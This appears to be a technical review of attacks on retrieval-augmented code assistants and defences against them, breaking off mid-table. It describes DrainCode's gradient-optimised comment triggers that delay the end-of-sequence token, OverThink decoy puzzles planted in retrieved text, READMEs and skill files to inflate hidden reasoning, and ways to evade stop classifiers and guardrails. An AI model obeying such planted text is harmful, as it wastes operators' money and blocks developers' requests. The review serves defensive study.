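# Defences against energy-latency and corpus-poisoning attacks on retrieval-augmented code assistants

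## How retrieved code reaches an assistant and how attackers use it

A retrieval-augmented code assistant is a language model that writes code using material fetched from a corpus and added to its prompt. The material may be functions from the developer's project, examples from public repositories, library documentation or written instructions. Developers use retrieval because a model's training data go out of date and rarely include a company's private code, and because a large project does not fit into one prompt. But retrieval also lets anyone who can write to the corpus influence the output without changing the model.

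Attackers can use that influence for an energy-latency attack, which makes the model use more computation, time or money than the task needs. They can also use it to make the model write insecure code, which the developer may then put into use. Both kinds of attack can begin with corpus poisoning, which places harmful entries in a retrieval corpus so that they reach the model's prompt. Defences include limits on output and spending, filters for the corpus, security advice in the prompt, and checks and signatures on code.

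### From request to finished code

Suppose a developer asks for a function that lets website visitors download a log file. The assistant's operator has already collected a retrieval corpus and often split its long files into pieces. The retriever ranks the corpus entries and picks those most relevant to the request. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (2026) names keyword search and embedding search as the two dominant approaches. Keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, scores an entry by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the request and every entry into lists of numbers, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, also covers exact matching of function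 names, searches along a graph of which function calls which, and mixtures of these methods.

The choice of retriever changes what an attacker's entry must look like. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compare two descriptions of one change to the Python library pandas. When a language model had rewritten the description in the code's own terms, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it seventh. With the developer's original title, embedding search ranked the file first and BM25 ranked it eighth, because the words "DOC" and "docs" shifted the ranking towards documentation. Over a larger set of edited problem statements, embedding search led by 0.121 on a ranking score from 0 to 1, but the lead shrank to 0.034 once BM25 could index whole files. A fixed mixture of the two rankings beat either alone. Xue and colleagues tested no attacks, but their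 results suggest that changing the retriever is a weak defence, because working code for the requested task, with the usual identifiers in it, is likely to score well by both shared words and meaning.

Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, set out the remaining steps. The retriever fetches a batch of candidates. An optional reranker then compares each candidate with the request more closely and keeps a smaller number, and a template joins the survivors to the request. If *q* is the request and *E* the set of surviving entries, the output is

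*y* = LLM(*q*, *E*).

An attacker who controls neither *q* nor the model can still change *y* by changing *E*. An entry that the reranker drops does nothing.

The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and its output so far, and selects one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* that the model continues until it emits an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its output, or reaches a fixed limit or some other stopping rule. The fixed limit on the tokens in one call is called the output-length cap. The end-of-sequence token has a probability like any other, so text in the prompt that lowers this probability lengthens the answer.

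Newer assistants work as agents and repeat the whole procedure many times for one task. The model requests a search, a file or a test run from the host, which is the program that runs the agent, assembles its prompts and determines whether to call the model again. The host carries out the request and adds the result to the next prompt. A poisoned entry can therefore enter the prompt partway through a task, through a search that the developer did not request.

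### Why longer output and longer prompts cost more

A model handles each call in two phases. It first reads the entire prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes this phase as quick but power-hungry. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that each output token requires its own pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues express the cost of an answer of *T* tokens as the sum of *c*ₜ from *t* = 1 to *T*, where *c*ₜ is the cost of step *t*. The cost of each step can also rise as the answer grows, because the model has to take all the earlier tokens into account when it generates a new one.

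In *Towards Green AI*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) measured the energy used by ten models of three to seven billion parameters on a single NVIDIA A10 graphics processor. With short prompts, the larger models used between 5.2 and 6.5 joules per output token. Reading the prompt took less than 23% of the energy in four of five workloads. It took between 65% and 84% only when the prompt was thousands of tokens long and the answer was at most ten. By the end of a 2,000-token answer, a token could use 20% more energy than at the start. Absolute figures depend on the model and the hardware. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports about 1.72 joules per generated token, with energy growing almost in proportion to model size.

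Some models waste energy even without an attack. In Solovyeva and Castor's tests, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B wrote an average of 300 tokens under a 300-token cap and used 1,567 joules per task. When told to reason step by step under a 2,000-token cap, it wrote 1,989 tokens and used 11,338 joules, but solved slightly fewer tasks (56% against 61%). For a model like this, the cap largely determines energy use, whether or not it is under attack.

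An agent's costs break down differently, with most of the money going on input. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work. In the median step, the model re-read about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Providers cache results for the unchanged beginning of a prompt and charge roughly a tenth of the normal input price to reuse them. Even at that discount, re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that input drove the cost, using eight different models in another agent that carried the full history into every round.

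Retained text can therefore raise cost without any long answer. At the prices that Zhu and colleagues list for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, 10,000 tokens of documentation cost about 6 cents when they first enter the prompt and the cache. If the host keeps them there for another 100 calls, re-reading them adds 50 cents. The average session in the trace had more than 80 calls, although the typical one was far shorter. Each call can also add text, so the total cost can grow with the square of the number of calls. Trimming the history reduces cost by less than it reduces tokens. According to *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), caching already makes much of the removable text cheap, and an agent that loses something it needs may search again, adding calls that each send the whole context.

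### Higher cost and harmful code

Attacks that slow models down and increase their energy use are older than code assistants. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that were no longer than ordinary ones but pushed a neural network towards its worst-case energy use and delay. On language models, these inputs often raised both about 30-fold. A 50-character input increased the response time of Microsoft Azure's translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. Part of the effect came from misspellings, which can split a word into more tokens. One typing error in "Athazagoraphobia" turned four tokens into seven. The effect on image classifiers, which process inputs of a fixed size, was only 1% to 3%.

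The same paper proposed an early form of today's caps: measure the resources that ordinary inputs use before deployment, set a threshold, and return an error for any input that exceeds it. Shumailov and colleagues also noted that limiting the number of requests is not enough, because an attacker can make each request use more resources without sending more requests. Later attacks on translation models delayed the token that ends a sentence, and *DRAINCODE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to retrieval corpora for code. Defences have lagged behind. Zhang and colleagues' survey found that most methods for shortening output are meant to reduce ordinary waste, and that few assume an attacker is trying to defeat them.

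If the attacker instead wants harmful code, the poisoned entry may contain a security flaw for the model to copy, as in the attack of Gadey and colleagues, or steer the model towards a software package that the attacker controls. In the log-file example, the finished function might also let a visitor download files from outside the log folder.

Both kinds of attacker have a reason to keep the requested function working, since broken code draws attention. The flawed download function still delivers log files correctly, and an answer three times as long as necessary may contain a correct solution followed by unused functions. The usual tests would pass in either case.

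### Who can poison a corpus, and with what knowledge

One route is to publish an altered copy of an existing corpus. In the scenario Wang and colleagues describe, the attacker inserts triggers into the copy and uploads it to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, where users download it without knowing it was altered. A trigger is the part of a poisoned entry that changes the model's behaviour. The attacker controls every entry in the copy but has to persuade people to use it instead of the original.

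An upstream contributor attacks through a source that people already use. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who can add entries to a public repository or dataset but has no further contact with the victim. They allow at most one poisoned entry for each task the attacker expects. The attack takes effect only if the victim imports that source and a later request retrieves a poisoned entry.

An attacker who operates a documentation service or tool can act without any import. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) describes an attacker who controls only what an already configured remote service returns. The user picks the task and the host decides whether to keep the returned text, but the attacker chooses that text and can change it from one call to the next. A clean security review therefore gives little assurance about what the service will return later.

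An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their position. A white-box attacker, such as anyone targeting an openly published model, has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input would lengthen the output most. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters. Some black-box attackers can send queries and time the replies. This works but is slow, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) notes that the search takes longer as it succeeds, because better attack inputs slow the target down. Others cannot query the target and have to reuse material that worked elsewhere. An attacker can also be white-box for one component and black-box for another. Wang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the model's parameters but no access to the retriever.

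An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If a filter removes comments full of random characters, for example, this attacker writes the comments in plain English. Gadey and colleagues assume an attacker who hopes to survive defences but has no access to them, so this attacker is not adaptive. Success rates from such a test are best read as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve, because an attacker who learns how the defence works can always send the original attack unchanged and may find a better one.

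### Where a defence can act

A poisoned entry passes five points at which a defender can intervene.

| Place | What a defence can do there | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Before ingestion | Screen entries for triggers; check provenance, meaning verifiable information on who produced the content and whether it has changed since | Text that a live service returns later |
| At retrieval | Drop suspicious entries; add security guidance to the prompt | Flawed entries that look like good answers |
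| During generation | Stop at an output-length cap or at signs of runaway text | Insecure code of normal length |
| Across a session | Enforce a session budget, a limit on tokens or money summed over all the model calls of one task | Any harm that fits within the budget |
| On the finished code | Run tests, scan for known weaknesses, check package names | Tokens already spent |

Only defences at the first two places have a chance of blocking both goals, because they can keep the poisoned text away from the model. However, a screener before ingestion must judge an entry without knowing which requests will retrieve it. Limits on generation and on sessions do not depend on judging the text, so they take little compute and are hard to fool, but they do not check whether the code is safe. Stopping generation early need not hurt the result. Solovyeva and Castor tested ten models without an attacker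 and found that three kept writing after they had finished the requested function. Suppressing this extra text saved 44% to 89% of the energy without lowering accuracy.

### How tests measure attacks and defences

Amplification is a task's resource use under attack divided by its resource use without attack. A task that normally takes 300 output tokens and takes 900 under attack has an amplification of 3. The ratio depends on the unit. In the sessions of Zhu and colleagues, output made up 11.2% of the cost, so tripling only the output would raise the bill by about 22%, an amplification of 1.22 in money. The figure would be higher if the extra text stayed in later prompts.

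Normal variation between runs complicates the measurement. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on the same task and found that the most expensive run cost, on average, about twice as much as the cheapest. In extreme cases, token counts differed by a factor of 30. A single pair of runs can therefore show an amplification of 2 without an attack, and a cost alarm set low enough to catch an attack that doubles the cost would also stop many legitimate tasks.

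The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. Studies differ in what they count as the effect. Gadey and colleagues count an attempt as successful only if the poisoned entry is among those placed in the prompt and the finished code contains the weakness that the attacker chose. A test that places the poisoned entry in the prompt by hand skips the first condition, so its success rate will tend to be higher.

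Pass@1 is the share of tasks on which the first generated program passes the tests. It shows whether a defence harms ordinary work, for instance because a cap cuts programs off before they are finished. It does not measure security, since the flawed download function would pass.

For detectors, the corresponding drawback is false positives. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector flags as harmful. Even a low rate can create a lot of work when poisoned entries are rare. In a corpus with 10,000 harmless entries and five poisoned ones, a detector that catches all five but has a false positive rate of 1% also flags 100 harmless entries, or twenty for every poisoned entry it catches.

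## Capping output length: the DrainCode experiment

An output-length cap is hard for attackers to get around, but it also cuts short honest users' answers when they exceed it, as Gu, Gao and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). A cap's value therefore depends on how much of the attack's overhead remains and how many good answers are cut short. In the DrainCode experiment, Wang and colleagues measured the remaining overhead at four different caps, but not the harm to honest users' answers.

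### How DrainCode delays the end of an answer

DrainCode adds a trigger, a short sequence of tokens, to snippets in the retrieval corpus. The trigger has no effect when the snippet runs, for instance because it sits in a comment. The attacker prepares the trigger in advance on a copy of the target model.

The attacker cannot see what victims will ask, so they first use a language model to invent a request, in the form of an unfinished function that someone might plausibly be writing when the retriever returns this snippet. They then feed the snippet, a placeholder trigger and the invented request into the target model together. They find promising replacements for the trigger's tokens using gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would alter a chosen score. The search runs for ten rounds, evaluating 64 candidate triggers in each and keeping the best one.

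The main part of the score is the average probability of the end-of-sequence token,

*S* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model ends its answer at position *i*. The search looks for triggers that make *S* small. A second part of the score rewards variety in the model's internal states, which draws the model away from its usual answer. A constraint also limits how far the trigger may shift the model's other predictions, so that the requested function stays correct.

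These aims conflict where the clean answer would have ended, because the trigger has to change the model's prediction a great deal there. The typical output fits this, with a correct function followed by unrequested code. In one example from the paper, the first two lines complete the task, and the model then writes unnecessary code until it reaches the limit.

### What the attack cost

Wang and colleagues attacked four open models of seven to eight billion parameters on two benchmarks. RepoEval has 373 tasks in which the model completes a function inside an existing project, and its corpus is the projects' own files. Odex has 945 programming problems, mostly with short answers, and a corpus of 34,000 entries of Python library documentation. The retriever was BM25, retrieved material could take up to 2,048 tokens of the prompt, and output was capped at 1,024 tokens. The energy figures cover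 only the graphics processor.

The table shows the white-box results, for which the attacker optimised the trigger on the same model that the victim used.

| Model | RepoEval: mean tokens, clean and attacked | RepoEval: energy amplification | Odex: mean tokens, clean and attacked | Odex: energy amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder-7B | 314 → 1,024 | 2.5 | 83 → 890 | 11.0 |
| CodeQwen-7B | 457 → 995 | 1.5 | 37 → 866 | 16.0 |
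| InternLM2-7B | 352 → 849 | 1.6 | 86 → 997 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 331 → 722 | 2.0 | 48 → 852 | 13.1 |

The smallest of the eight energy increases was 49%, for CodeQwen on RepoEval, but the paper's abstract gives this figure as the maximum ("up to" 49%). On Odex, the same model used sixteen times as much energy under attack as it did without the attack. A defender who planned for a 49% increase would badly underestimate the attack.

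The attack usually reduced correctness only slightly. For example, DeepSeekCoder's Pass@1 on RepoEval fell from 33.1% to 31.9%. Wang and colleagues say that the attacked models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy, but on Odex, CodeQwen kept only 88% (15.3% down to 13.4%) and InternLM2 kept 92%. Developers may also not notice the attack by reading the code. Three programmers who did not know which method had produced each sample rated the readability of attacked RepoEval code at 4.19 out of 5, against 4.20 for clean code.

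The attack depends on a good guess at the user's request. When Wang and colleagues left that guess blank, DeepSeekCoder's answers under attack averaged 423 tokens on RepoEval instead of 1,024. On Odex they averaged 81, slightly fewer than in the clean run. Replacing the optimised trigger with random tokens gave 412 tokens on RepoEval and 155 on Odex, so even unoptimised clutter in the prompt lengthens answers somewhat.

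Triggers were also weaker when the attacker had optimised them on a different model from the victim's. On RepoEval, all twelve such combinations produced average answers of between 601 and 647 tokens, or 1.3 to 2 times the clean length. Wang and colleagues conclude that latency and energy still rose by at least 70% in this setting. Their figures for Odex support this, but on RepoEval energy use did not rise by 70% in any of the twelve combinations, and in four it was lower than in the clean run. CodeQwen was the target in three of those four. With a trigger optimised on InternLM2, it wrote 33% more tokens than in the clean run but used 35% less energy. Longer answers from the same model should not take less energy, so something other than output length probably affected the readings. Small differences in energy are therefore hard to interpret anywhere in the paper, including in the test of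 caps.

All four models are now old, and there seems to be no published retest on current ones. Gu and colleagues' September 2026 survey repeats DrainCode's headline figures without rerunning the experiment. Repeating it directly on closed commercial models would be difficult because, as *ThinkTrap* (2025) points out, such methods need token probabilities, which popular commercial interfaces usually withhold. An attacker could still try triggers from an open model on a closed one, but Wang and colleagues tested transfer only among their four small models and say that larger or proprietary models could behave differently.

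An attacker may not need gradients. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, poisoned question-answering corpora with documents written by a language model and raised token use up to 13-fold. A cap's effect should not depend on how the attacker lengthens the answer, so the next question is how much any such attack can gain under a given cap.

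### The most that a cap lets through

Let *L* be the cap and *m* the mean length of clean answers. No attacked answer can be longer than *L*, so the mean attacked length cannot be either. Dividing by the clean mean gives

length amplification ≤ *L* / *m*.

The bound holds for every attack, including one by an adaptive attacker who knows the cap, but it applies to averages over a set of tasks. Under a cap of 1,024 tokens, an individual answer that would normally take 20 tokens can still grow about 51-fold.

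Strong attacks come close to this bound, so reported amplification depends heavily on the test's settings. Wang and colleagues also ran DrainCode on Odex problems with three prompt styles and no retrieval. DeepSeekCoder's clean answers averaged 43, 18 and 29 tokens, while its attacked answers averaged 1,024 tokens with every style. The length amplification factors were therefore 24, 58 and 35, although the attacked answers used nearly the same energy in each case. For this reason, Gu and colleagues advise treating such factors as a property of the deployment as much as of the attack.

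Wang and colleagues tested caps directly by attacking DeepSeekCoder-7B at four output-length limits. The length and energy ratios in the table compare each attacked run with the clean run at 1,024 tokens.

| Benchmark and cap | Bound *L*/*m* | Length ratio | Energy per task (joules) | Energy ratio | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoEval, clean, 1,024 | – | 1 | 3,350 | 1 | 33.1% |
| RepoEval, attacked, 256 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 3,385 | 1.01 | 28.7% |
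| RepoEval, attacked, 512 | 1.63 | 1.55 | 4,036 | 1.20 | 28.9% |
| RepoEval, attacked, 1,024 | 3.26 | 3.26 | 8,532 | 2.55 | 31.9% |
| RepoEval, attacked, 2,048 | 6.53 | 5.88 | 14,849 | 4.43 | 29.6% |
| Odex, clean, 1,024 | – | 1 | 734 | 1 | 31.5% |
| Odex, attacked, 256 | 3.07 | 3.06 | 3,883 | 5.29 | 31.1% |
| Odex, attacked, 512 | 6.14 | 6.13 | 3,997 | 5.45 | 30.9% |
| Odex, attacked, 1,024 | 12.28 | 10.67 | 8,086 | 11.02 | 31.1% |
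| Odex, attacked, 2,048 | 24.56 | 24.44 | 14,411 | 19.65 | 30.7% |

The bound explains why the same 256-token cap works so differently on the two benchmarks. Clean answers on RepoEval average 314 tokens, so the cap makes attacked answers shorter than the average clean answer was without it, and nearly all the extra energy use disappears. Clean answers on Odex average 83 tokens, so attacked answers still triple in length under the cap.

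*L*/*m* does not explain why tripling the length on Odex multiplied the energy by 5.3. It limits tokens, and it limits energy only if each token uses about the same energy in the clean and attacked runs. Dividing the whole task's energy by its tokens gives between 7 and 11 joules per token in most of the DeepSeekCoder runs, but 13.5 and 15.2 in the two runs with a 256-token cap. Halving the cap on Odex from 512 to 256 halved the tokens but reduced the energy by only 3%. The fixed energy needed to read the prompt cannot account for this, since the whole clean task, including the prompt, used just 734 joules. Wang and colleagues offer no explanation. At 8 joules per token, the attacked Odex answers would have used about 2,000 joules under the 256-token cap, or 2.8 times the clean figure. The measured 5.3 may therefore overstate the increase in energy that such a cap allows, though only a repeat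 of the measurement could settle this.

### Does truncation stop the attack?

Wang and colleagues conclude from this test that truncation does not neutralise the attack, because Pass@1 stays between 28% and 31% even at 256 tokens. But a stable Pass@1 only means that the attack is likely to go unnoticed. The harm is the extra energy use. On RepoEval, the 256-token cap cut the extra energy from 155% to 1%, which contradicts their conclusion. The Odex results support it, since energy use there was still five times the normal level.

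On RepoEval, attacked tasks under the 256-token cap took 20.2 seconds, against 15.3 seconds for clean tasks, although their answers were 20% shorter. Each token took more time and energy in this run than in the others. If the slowdown is real, the cap reduced the operator's electricity use, but users still waited a third longer.

The stable Pass@1 is good news for defenders. The correct function tends to come first and the surplus afterwards, so a cut at 256 tokens mostly removes surplus. On Odex, the attacked model under the tightest cap solved 31.1% of tasks, almost as many as the clean model solved under a cap four times as high.

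Measuring how much the cap itself lowers Pass@1 would require clean runs at each limit, but Wang and colleagues measured clean Pass@1 only at 1,024 tokens. On RepoEval, Pass@1 was 33.1% in that clean run and 28.7% under attack with the 256-token cap, a difference of about 16 tasks out of 373. The cap may have cut off good functions, the trigger may have made the generated code worse, or the difference may be partly chance. Chance is plausible because attacked Pass@1 was also only 29.6% at 2,048 tokens, where truncation should matter least.

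The lower cap of 256 tokens would cut off some clean answers. Clean answers averaged 314 tokens and none exceeded 1,024, so at least 7.5% of them must have been longer than 256. The number that needed the extra length is unknown, because models often keep writing after a correct solution.

A clean run at 256 tokens would also give a second baseline for cost. The table compares against the clean run at 1,024 tokens, which shows how far an attack could raise an operator's current bill. But the cap makes clean tasks cheaper too, so the attack adds more than 1% to the cost of a capped clean task.

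### A separate cap for each kind of task

No single cap suits both benchmarks. A limit of 125 tokens would hold Odex answers to 1.5 times their clean mean length, but would truncate many RepoEval functions. A limit of 470 tokens would hold RepoEval answers to 1.5 times their clean mean, but would let Odex answers reach 5.6 times theirs. An assistant that handles both kinds of work could set a lower limit for short snippets than for whole functions.

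To set these limits, operators need the whole distribution of lengths from their own clean, correct answers, not just the mean length *m*. By Markov's inequality, the share of clean answers that reach length *L* is at most *m*/*L*, the reciprocal of the bound on amplification. On Odex, this guarantees that no more than 33% of clean answers reach 256 tokens. The true share is probably much smaller, but to guarantee a share of at most 1% from the mean alone, an operator would have to set the cap at 100 times the mean, which would allow 100-fold amplification. If the distribution shows that 99% of clean, correct answers fit within four times the mean, a cap at that point cuts off 1% of them and limits amplification to a factor of four.

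In *Babbling Suppression*, Solovyeva and Castor (2026) asked ten small models to write functions, with output limited to 1,000 tokens. Correct Python solutions usually ended between the 100th and 200th token, but for three of the models they could end around the 400th. Limits may therefore have to differ by model as well as by task.

The system should also estimate the right output length before retrieval, using only the user's request, so that a corpus attacker cannot influence the estimate. If a model reads the retrieved snippets first, a poisoned snippet can affect how many tokens it decides the task needs.

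*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) makes a broader objection to hard limits. It describes an attack that fills the memory of the server running the model. The attack had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which the paper attributes to the model's strict length limits and its tendency to stop early. The paper still rejects such limits as a long-term defence, arguing without measurements that they would restrict uses that need long contexts, such as analysing whole code repositories. This objection applies less to code completion, because most of the context is input, and a model can read a very large project to write a 200-token function. It has more force for tasks with long outputs, such as rewriting entire files, and Gu and colleagues likewise warn that caps do the most harm to difficult but legitimate requests.

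*PD³F* (2025) describes a gentler variant that raises the score of the end-of-sequence token as the answer approaches a chosen length, making the model more likely to stop. In a test with three attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that score stayed low throughout answers of up to 4,096 tokens without the method. With the method on and a bound of 1,000 tokens, it rose sharply near the bound. This could let the model finish a statement that a hard cap would cut off. The method also acts directly on the end-of-sequence score, which DrainCode suppresses, and a trigger cannot disable it because the server makes the adjustment. But with a bound of 1,000 tokens, answers like those on Odex can still grow about twelvefold.

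Asking the model to be brief does not guarantee a short response. Gu and colleagues cite a prompting method that shortened responses by about 48% in ordinary use, but they stress that a model can exceed a requested length. In a retrieval-augmented assistant, the request for brevity also appears in the same prompt as the poisoned snippet.

Even a well-chosen cap leaves an attacker free to cause more calls or longer prompts, which only a session budget would limit.

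### Stopping when the requested function is complete

If a model writes surplus code after a correct function, the server could stop generation at the end of the function and save most of the tokens that a cap would allow. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Stop?*, checked 2,000 ordinary outputs from five code models by hand and found surplus text in 59% to 100% of them, depending on the model and language. On Python tasks, CodeLlama-7B needed 51 tokens on average but always wrote 300, the cap.

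CodeFast attaches a very small classifier to the model. At each token, the classifier reads the model's internal state and predicts whether the useful code has ended. CodeFast takes the majority prediction for each line, so that one wrong prediction doesn't stop generation too soon. Generation became 1.34 to 4.52 times as fast, and the largest loss in Pass@1 was 0.2 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues tested CodeFast only on the surplus code that models ordinarily generate. Five of its nine authors later worked on DrainCode, but the DrainCode paper cites CodeFast without testing it as a defence. CodeFast might well stop the published attack, because DrainCode's unused functions closely resemble the surplus code that CodeFast was trained to recognise. However, an adaptive attacker with a copy of CodeFast's classifier could add its stop signal to the attack's score and search for triggers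 that suppress both that signal and the end-of-sequence token. DrainCode already uses gradients to lower the token's probability, and the classifier is a simple function of the same internal state.

Solovyeva and Castor's method uses programming tools in place of a trained classifier. As the model writes, a program checks whether the text so far contains what looks like a complete function, then whether it is valid code, and then whether it passes tests the developer supplied in advance. If it passes, generation stops. Mean energy use fell in 29 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 65%. The checks raised the energy per token by as much as 24%, so models that already stopped on time sometimes used slightly more energy overall.

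The savings depend on the model solving the task, because a function that fails its tests never triggers the stop. On one Java benchmark, where models solved only 1% to 20% of the problems, almost nothing changed. The same limitation would weaken the method against DrainCode, since DeepSeekCoder solved 31.9% of the attacked RepoEval tasks. If each solved task stopped at the clean average of 314 tokens and the rest ran to 1,024, the mean would be about 797 tokens, or 2.5 times the clean average, compared with 3.3 times without the method. Running the tests during generation also executes unreviewed code that a poisoned entry may have shaped, so the tests need an isolated environment.

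Stopping at the first complete function, without running the tests, would also help with failed tasks. In Python, the function ends when a line returns to the outer level of indentation, and in Java when the braces balance. This could stop generation too early, because the function may call a helper that the model has yet to write. Solovyeva and Castor's Java version allows for this by keeping functions that refer to missing names, and Guo and colleagues counted every function that the target calls as useful when they labelled their training data. A server could similarly stop once the requested function and everything it calls exist. Neither paper tests such a rule on its own or under attack.

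An attacker who knew the rule would put the extra output where the rule does not apply. The model might write long comments before the function, pad the body with needless branches, or call unnecessary helpers. Some of this happens without an attacker. Guo and colleagues show CodeLlama-13B repeating comments up to the limit without writing the function. A trigger that produces such text while keeping the code correct may be harder to find than DrainCode's, since it has to change the function itself, not just what follows it. If an attacker does find one, the completeness check never fires and the answer runs to the cap.

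## Retrieved text that inflates hidden reasoning: the OverThink experiments

The OverThink attack plants a decoy problem, a puzzle the user never asked about, in text that the assistant retrieves. The decoy makes a reasoning model write more intermediate steps before it answers. Many providers hide these steps from the user but still charge for them, so the attack can make a request far more expensive without lengthening the answer. A limit on the length of the finished code does not prevent this.

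### How a decoy problem works

The attacker picks a problem that looks harmless but takes many steps to solve, such as a Sudoku or an exercise about a Markov decision process (a mathematical model of sequential choices under uncertainty). The attacker surrounds it with instructions to solve the problem without showing the working in the answer. The model works on the problem in its hidden reasoning, then usually answers the user's question as well as it would have without the attack.

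An all-purpose decoy fits into any document because it is just an instruction to solve the problem first. A topical decoy presents the problem as necessary for answering the question, so the attacker has to know roughly what users will ask. An automated search can strengthen both kinds. A language model writes variants, the attacker counts the reasoning tokens each one causes, and the best variants serve as examples for the next round. On five questions put to OpenAI's o1, the search raised the all-purpose decoy's amplification from 9.7 to 18.1. The search needs only token counts, so, unlike DrainCode's gradient search, it works on closed commercial models.

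Harder decoy problems do not always make the model reason for longer. When one decoy demanded several long calculations, the model skipped them and proceeded as if the results agreed. Another decoy failed because the model flagged it as unusual and answered the user's question without solving the decoy.

### What the decoys cost

The main experiments used an all-purpose decoy on nine reasoning models and three question-answering datasets. SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages, FreshQA has questions about current facts with whole articles as context, and MuSR has longer puzzles such as murder mysteries. Reasoning grew by up to 46 times on SQuAD, 13 times on FreshQA and 12 times on MuSR. The table gives rounded token counts for six of the models.

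| Model | SQuAD: visible answer, clean and attacked | SQuAD: reasoning, clean and attacked | SQuAD: reasoning amplification | FreshQA: reasoning amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 30 → 40 | 160 → 7,440 | 46 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 20 → 40 | 160 → 6,120 | 39 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 20 → 20 | 150 → 2,940 | 20 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 → 40 | 220 → 4,450 | 20 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 390 → 100 | 140 → 2,870 | 20 | 5 |
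| Mistral | 20 → 20 | 260 → 3,490 | 13 | 3 |

Claude 3.7's visible answers shrank to about a quarter of their normal length while its reasoning grew twentyfold, so an alarm for unusually long answers would not have gone off. The six models' accuracy on these two datasets stayed within about five percentage points of the clean runs.

The decoy seems to add a roughly fixed amount of work. Under attack, o1 used about 7,400 reasoning tokens on SQuAD and 7,100 on FreshQA. The amplification differs mainly because clean FreshQA questions take more than three times as much reasoning as clean SQuAD questions. In a long coding session, an extra 7,000 tokens would hardly matter if they were added once, but they would matter if the poisoned text stayed in the prompt and the model solved the decoy problem again at every call.

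The researchers also built 90 clean and 90 poisoned samples for coding agents, mostly requests for Python applications such as a blackjack game. They placed the decoys in README files, source code or skill files, which are written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Reasoning grew by up to 17 times. The agent sometimes solved the decoy directly and sometimes wrote an extra script to solve it. Writing a script moves some of the extra tokens from the reasoning into ordinary output, but the developer may notice the script.

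In the question-answering tests, the researchers inserted the decoy into text that they had already retrieved, so the results leave out the retrieval step.

### A cap that counts reasoning

A cap on visible output would let through every attacked answer in the table, but a cap on all generated tokens restores the bound *L*/*m* from the DrainCode experiment, as long as *m* includes the clean reasoning. On SQuAD, o1 generated 194 hidden and visible tokens per clean question and 7,479 per attacked question, a 39-fold increase. A cap of 1,000 total tokens would have limited the increase to about fivefold.

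The same cap would be too low for FreshQA, where o1's reasoning on clean inputs averaged 565 tokens with a standard deviation of 558. A cap of 1,000 tokens would probably cut off the reasoning on a fair number of legitimate questions. Operators need the distribution of total length for each kind of task, as they do for visible code.

Model APIs give operators different ways to limit reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI billed reasoning tokens as output, reported their number with each response and counted them towards the maximum output length. Anthropic let developers set a thinking budget within the overall maximum. OpenAI also offered an effort setting, but such a setting only influences how much the model reasons and doesn't guarantee a maximum. These controls change between model generations, so an operator has to check which ones a given model enforces.

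Cutting reasoning short does more damage than cutting off surplus code. DrainCode's outputs usually began with the correct function, so a cap removed mostly padding. A reasoning model gives its answer last, so if it reaches the cap while still working on the decoy, the operator pays for the reasoning and the developer gets no code. The cap limits the bill, but the attacker still blocks the request. An automatic retry with the same retrieved text would probably fail in the same way, while a retry without that text would avoid the decoy but lose the context.

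A server that controls the model can instead end the reasoning at the limit and make the model answer from the reasoning it has completed. This usually produces an answer, though possibly a worse one. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a study of poisoned training data, found that accuracy on three benchmarks rose significantly with a larger thinking budget. A decoy in the prompt could make the loss of accuracy greater, because the model may have spent most of its budget on the decoy.

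### Filtering and paraphrasing the retrieved text

The researchers tried commercial and open-source guardrails, which look for unsafe content or attempts to override instructions. None of the three, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, flagged the decoys. The researchers then tried two defences that change the retrieved text. In the first, GPT-4o keeps only the parts relevant to the question. In the second, GPT-4o paraphrases the text, which should break attacks that depend on exact wording.

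The OverThink experiments tested both on o1 with FreshQA in 2025, and again on MuSR in work published in 2026. The table gives the amount of reasoning as a multiple of that in the clean run without a defence, followed by accuracy.

| Attack and defence | o1 on FreshQA | MuSR |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 1; 100% | 1; 60% |
| All-purpose decoy, no defence | 9.7; 100% | 6.8; 100% |
| All-purpose decoy, filtered | 0.8; 100% | 5.6; 0% |
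| Topical decoy, filtered | 0.8; 100% | 0.8; 30% |
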